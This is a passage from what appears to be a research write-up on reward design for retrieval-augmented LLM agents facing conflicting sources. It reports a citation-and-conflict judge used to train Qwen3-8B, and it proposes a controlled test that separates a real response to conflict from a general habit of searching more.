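Zhao and colleagues rewarded the handling of conflicts more directly. Their judging model applies up to six checks in order. It looks for a relevant citation, a second supporting source, and independence between the sources. It then checks whether the answer acknowledged any conflict, attributed the competing claims to their sources, and weighed those sources by authority and date. Each answer is labeled from 1 to 6 for the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. A judge based on Qwen3-4B gave the correct label in 83.9% of 1,160 test cases.

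The team then used this judge to train Qwen3-8B for 200 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro independently scored the answers to 512 questions before and after training, and the average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Most of this gain came from the basic checks. The number of answers without a valid citation fell from 186 to 20. Because more answers reached the conflict check, the number that failed by missing a conflict rose from 63 to 110. The share of answers reaching this check that missed a conflict fell only from 39% to 35%.

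The retrieved documents were fixed, so this experiment could not teach the model to search again. The reward also did not depend on whether the answer was true. Training improved the model's citations and somewhat improved how it explained conflicts. These gains would be most useful combined with a method that trains the search itself.

Other rewards target the value or length of a search. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rewards a retrieval when it makes the model more likely to give the correct answer, which could favor a page that corrects a mistake. Length penalties reward shorter reasoning, so they could discourage an agent from checking further when sources conflict.

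### Separating a response to conflict from a general habit

A simple first test of training is whether it raises the added effort $\Delta$, the difference in searches with and without a conflict. Suppose an agent makes two searches in both cases before training. If it makes three in both cases afterward, $\Delta$ is still zero and training has taught it to search more in general. If it makes three only when the sources conflict, $\Delta$ has risen to one. The test can compare the trained agent's search counts on EchoSpec's false and true echoes, which are already a matched pair of conditions.

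Search counts alone would miss an agent that learned to choose a better source without searching longer. The three versions of the museum question can separate these possibilities:

| What training taught | The pages agree | The pages disagree, and the website lists the price | The pages disagree, and the website lists no price |
|---|---|---|---|
| More searching | More searches | More searches | More searches |
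| Better source choice | Opens the website | Opens the website | Opens the website |
| More abstention | Declines more often | Declines more often | Declines more often |
| A response to conflict | No change | Opens the website, then answers | Opens the website, then reports both prices |

The test should include the agent before training and a control agent trained on equally long demonstrations on the same questions, but with no false claims in the collection. If the control resisted new false claims as well as the agent trained on conflicts did, the benefit would have come from learning to search for several facts in sequence, not from the conflicts in the training data.
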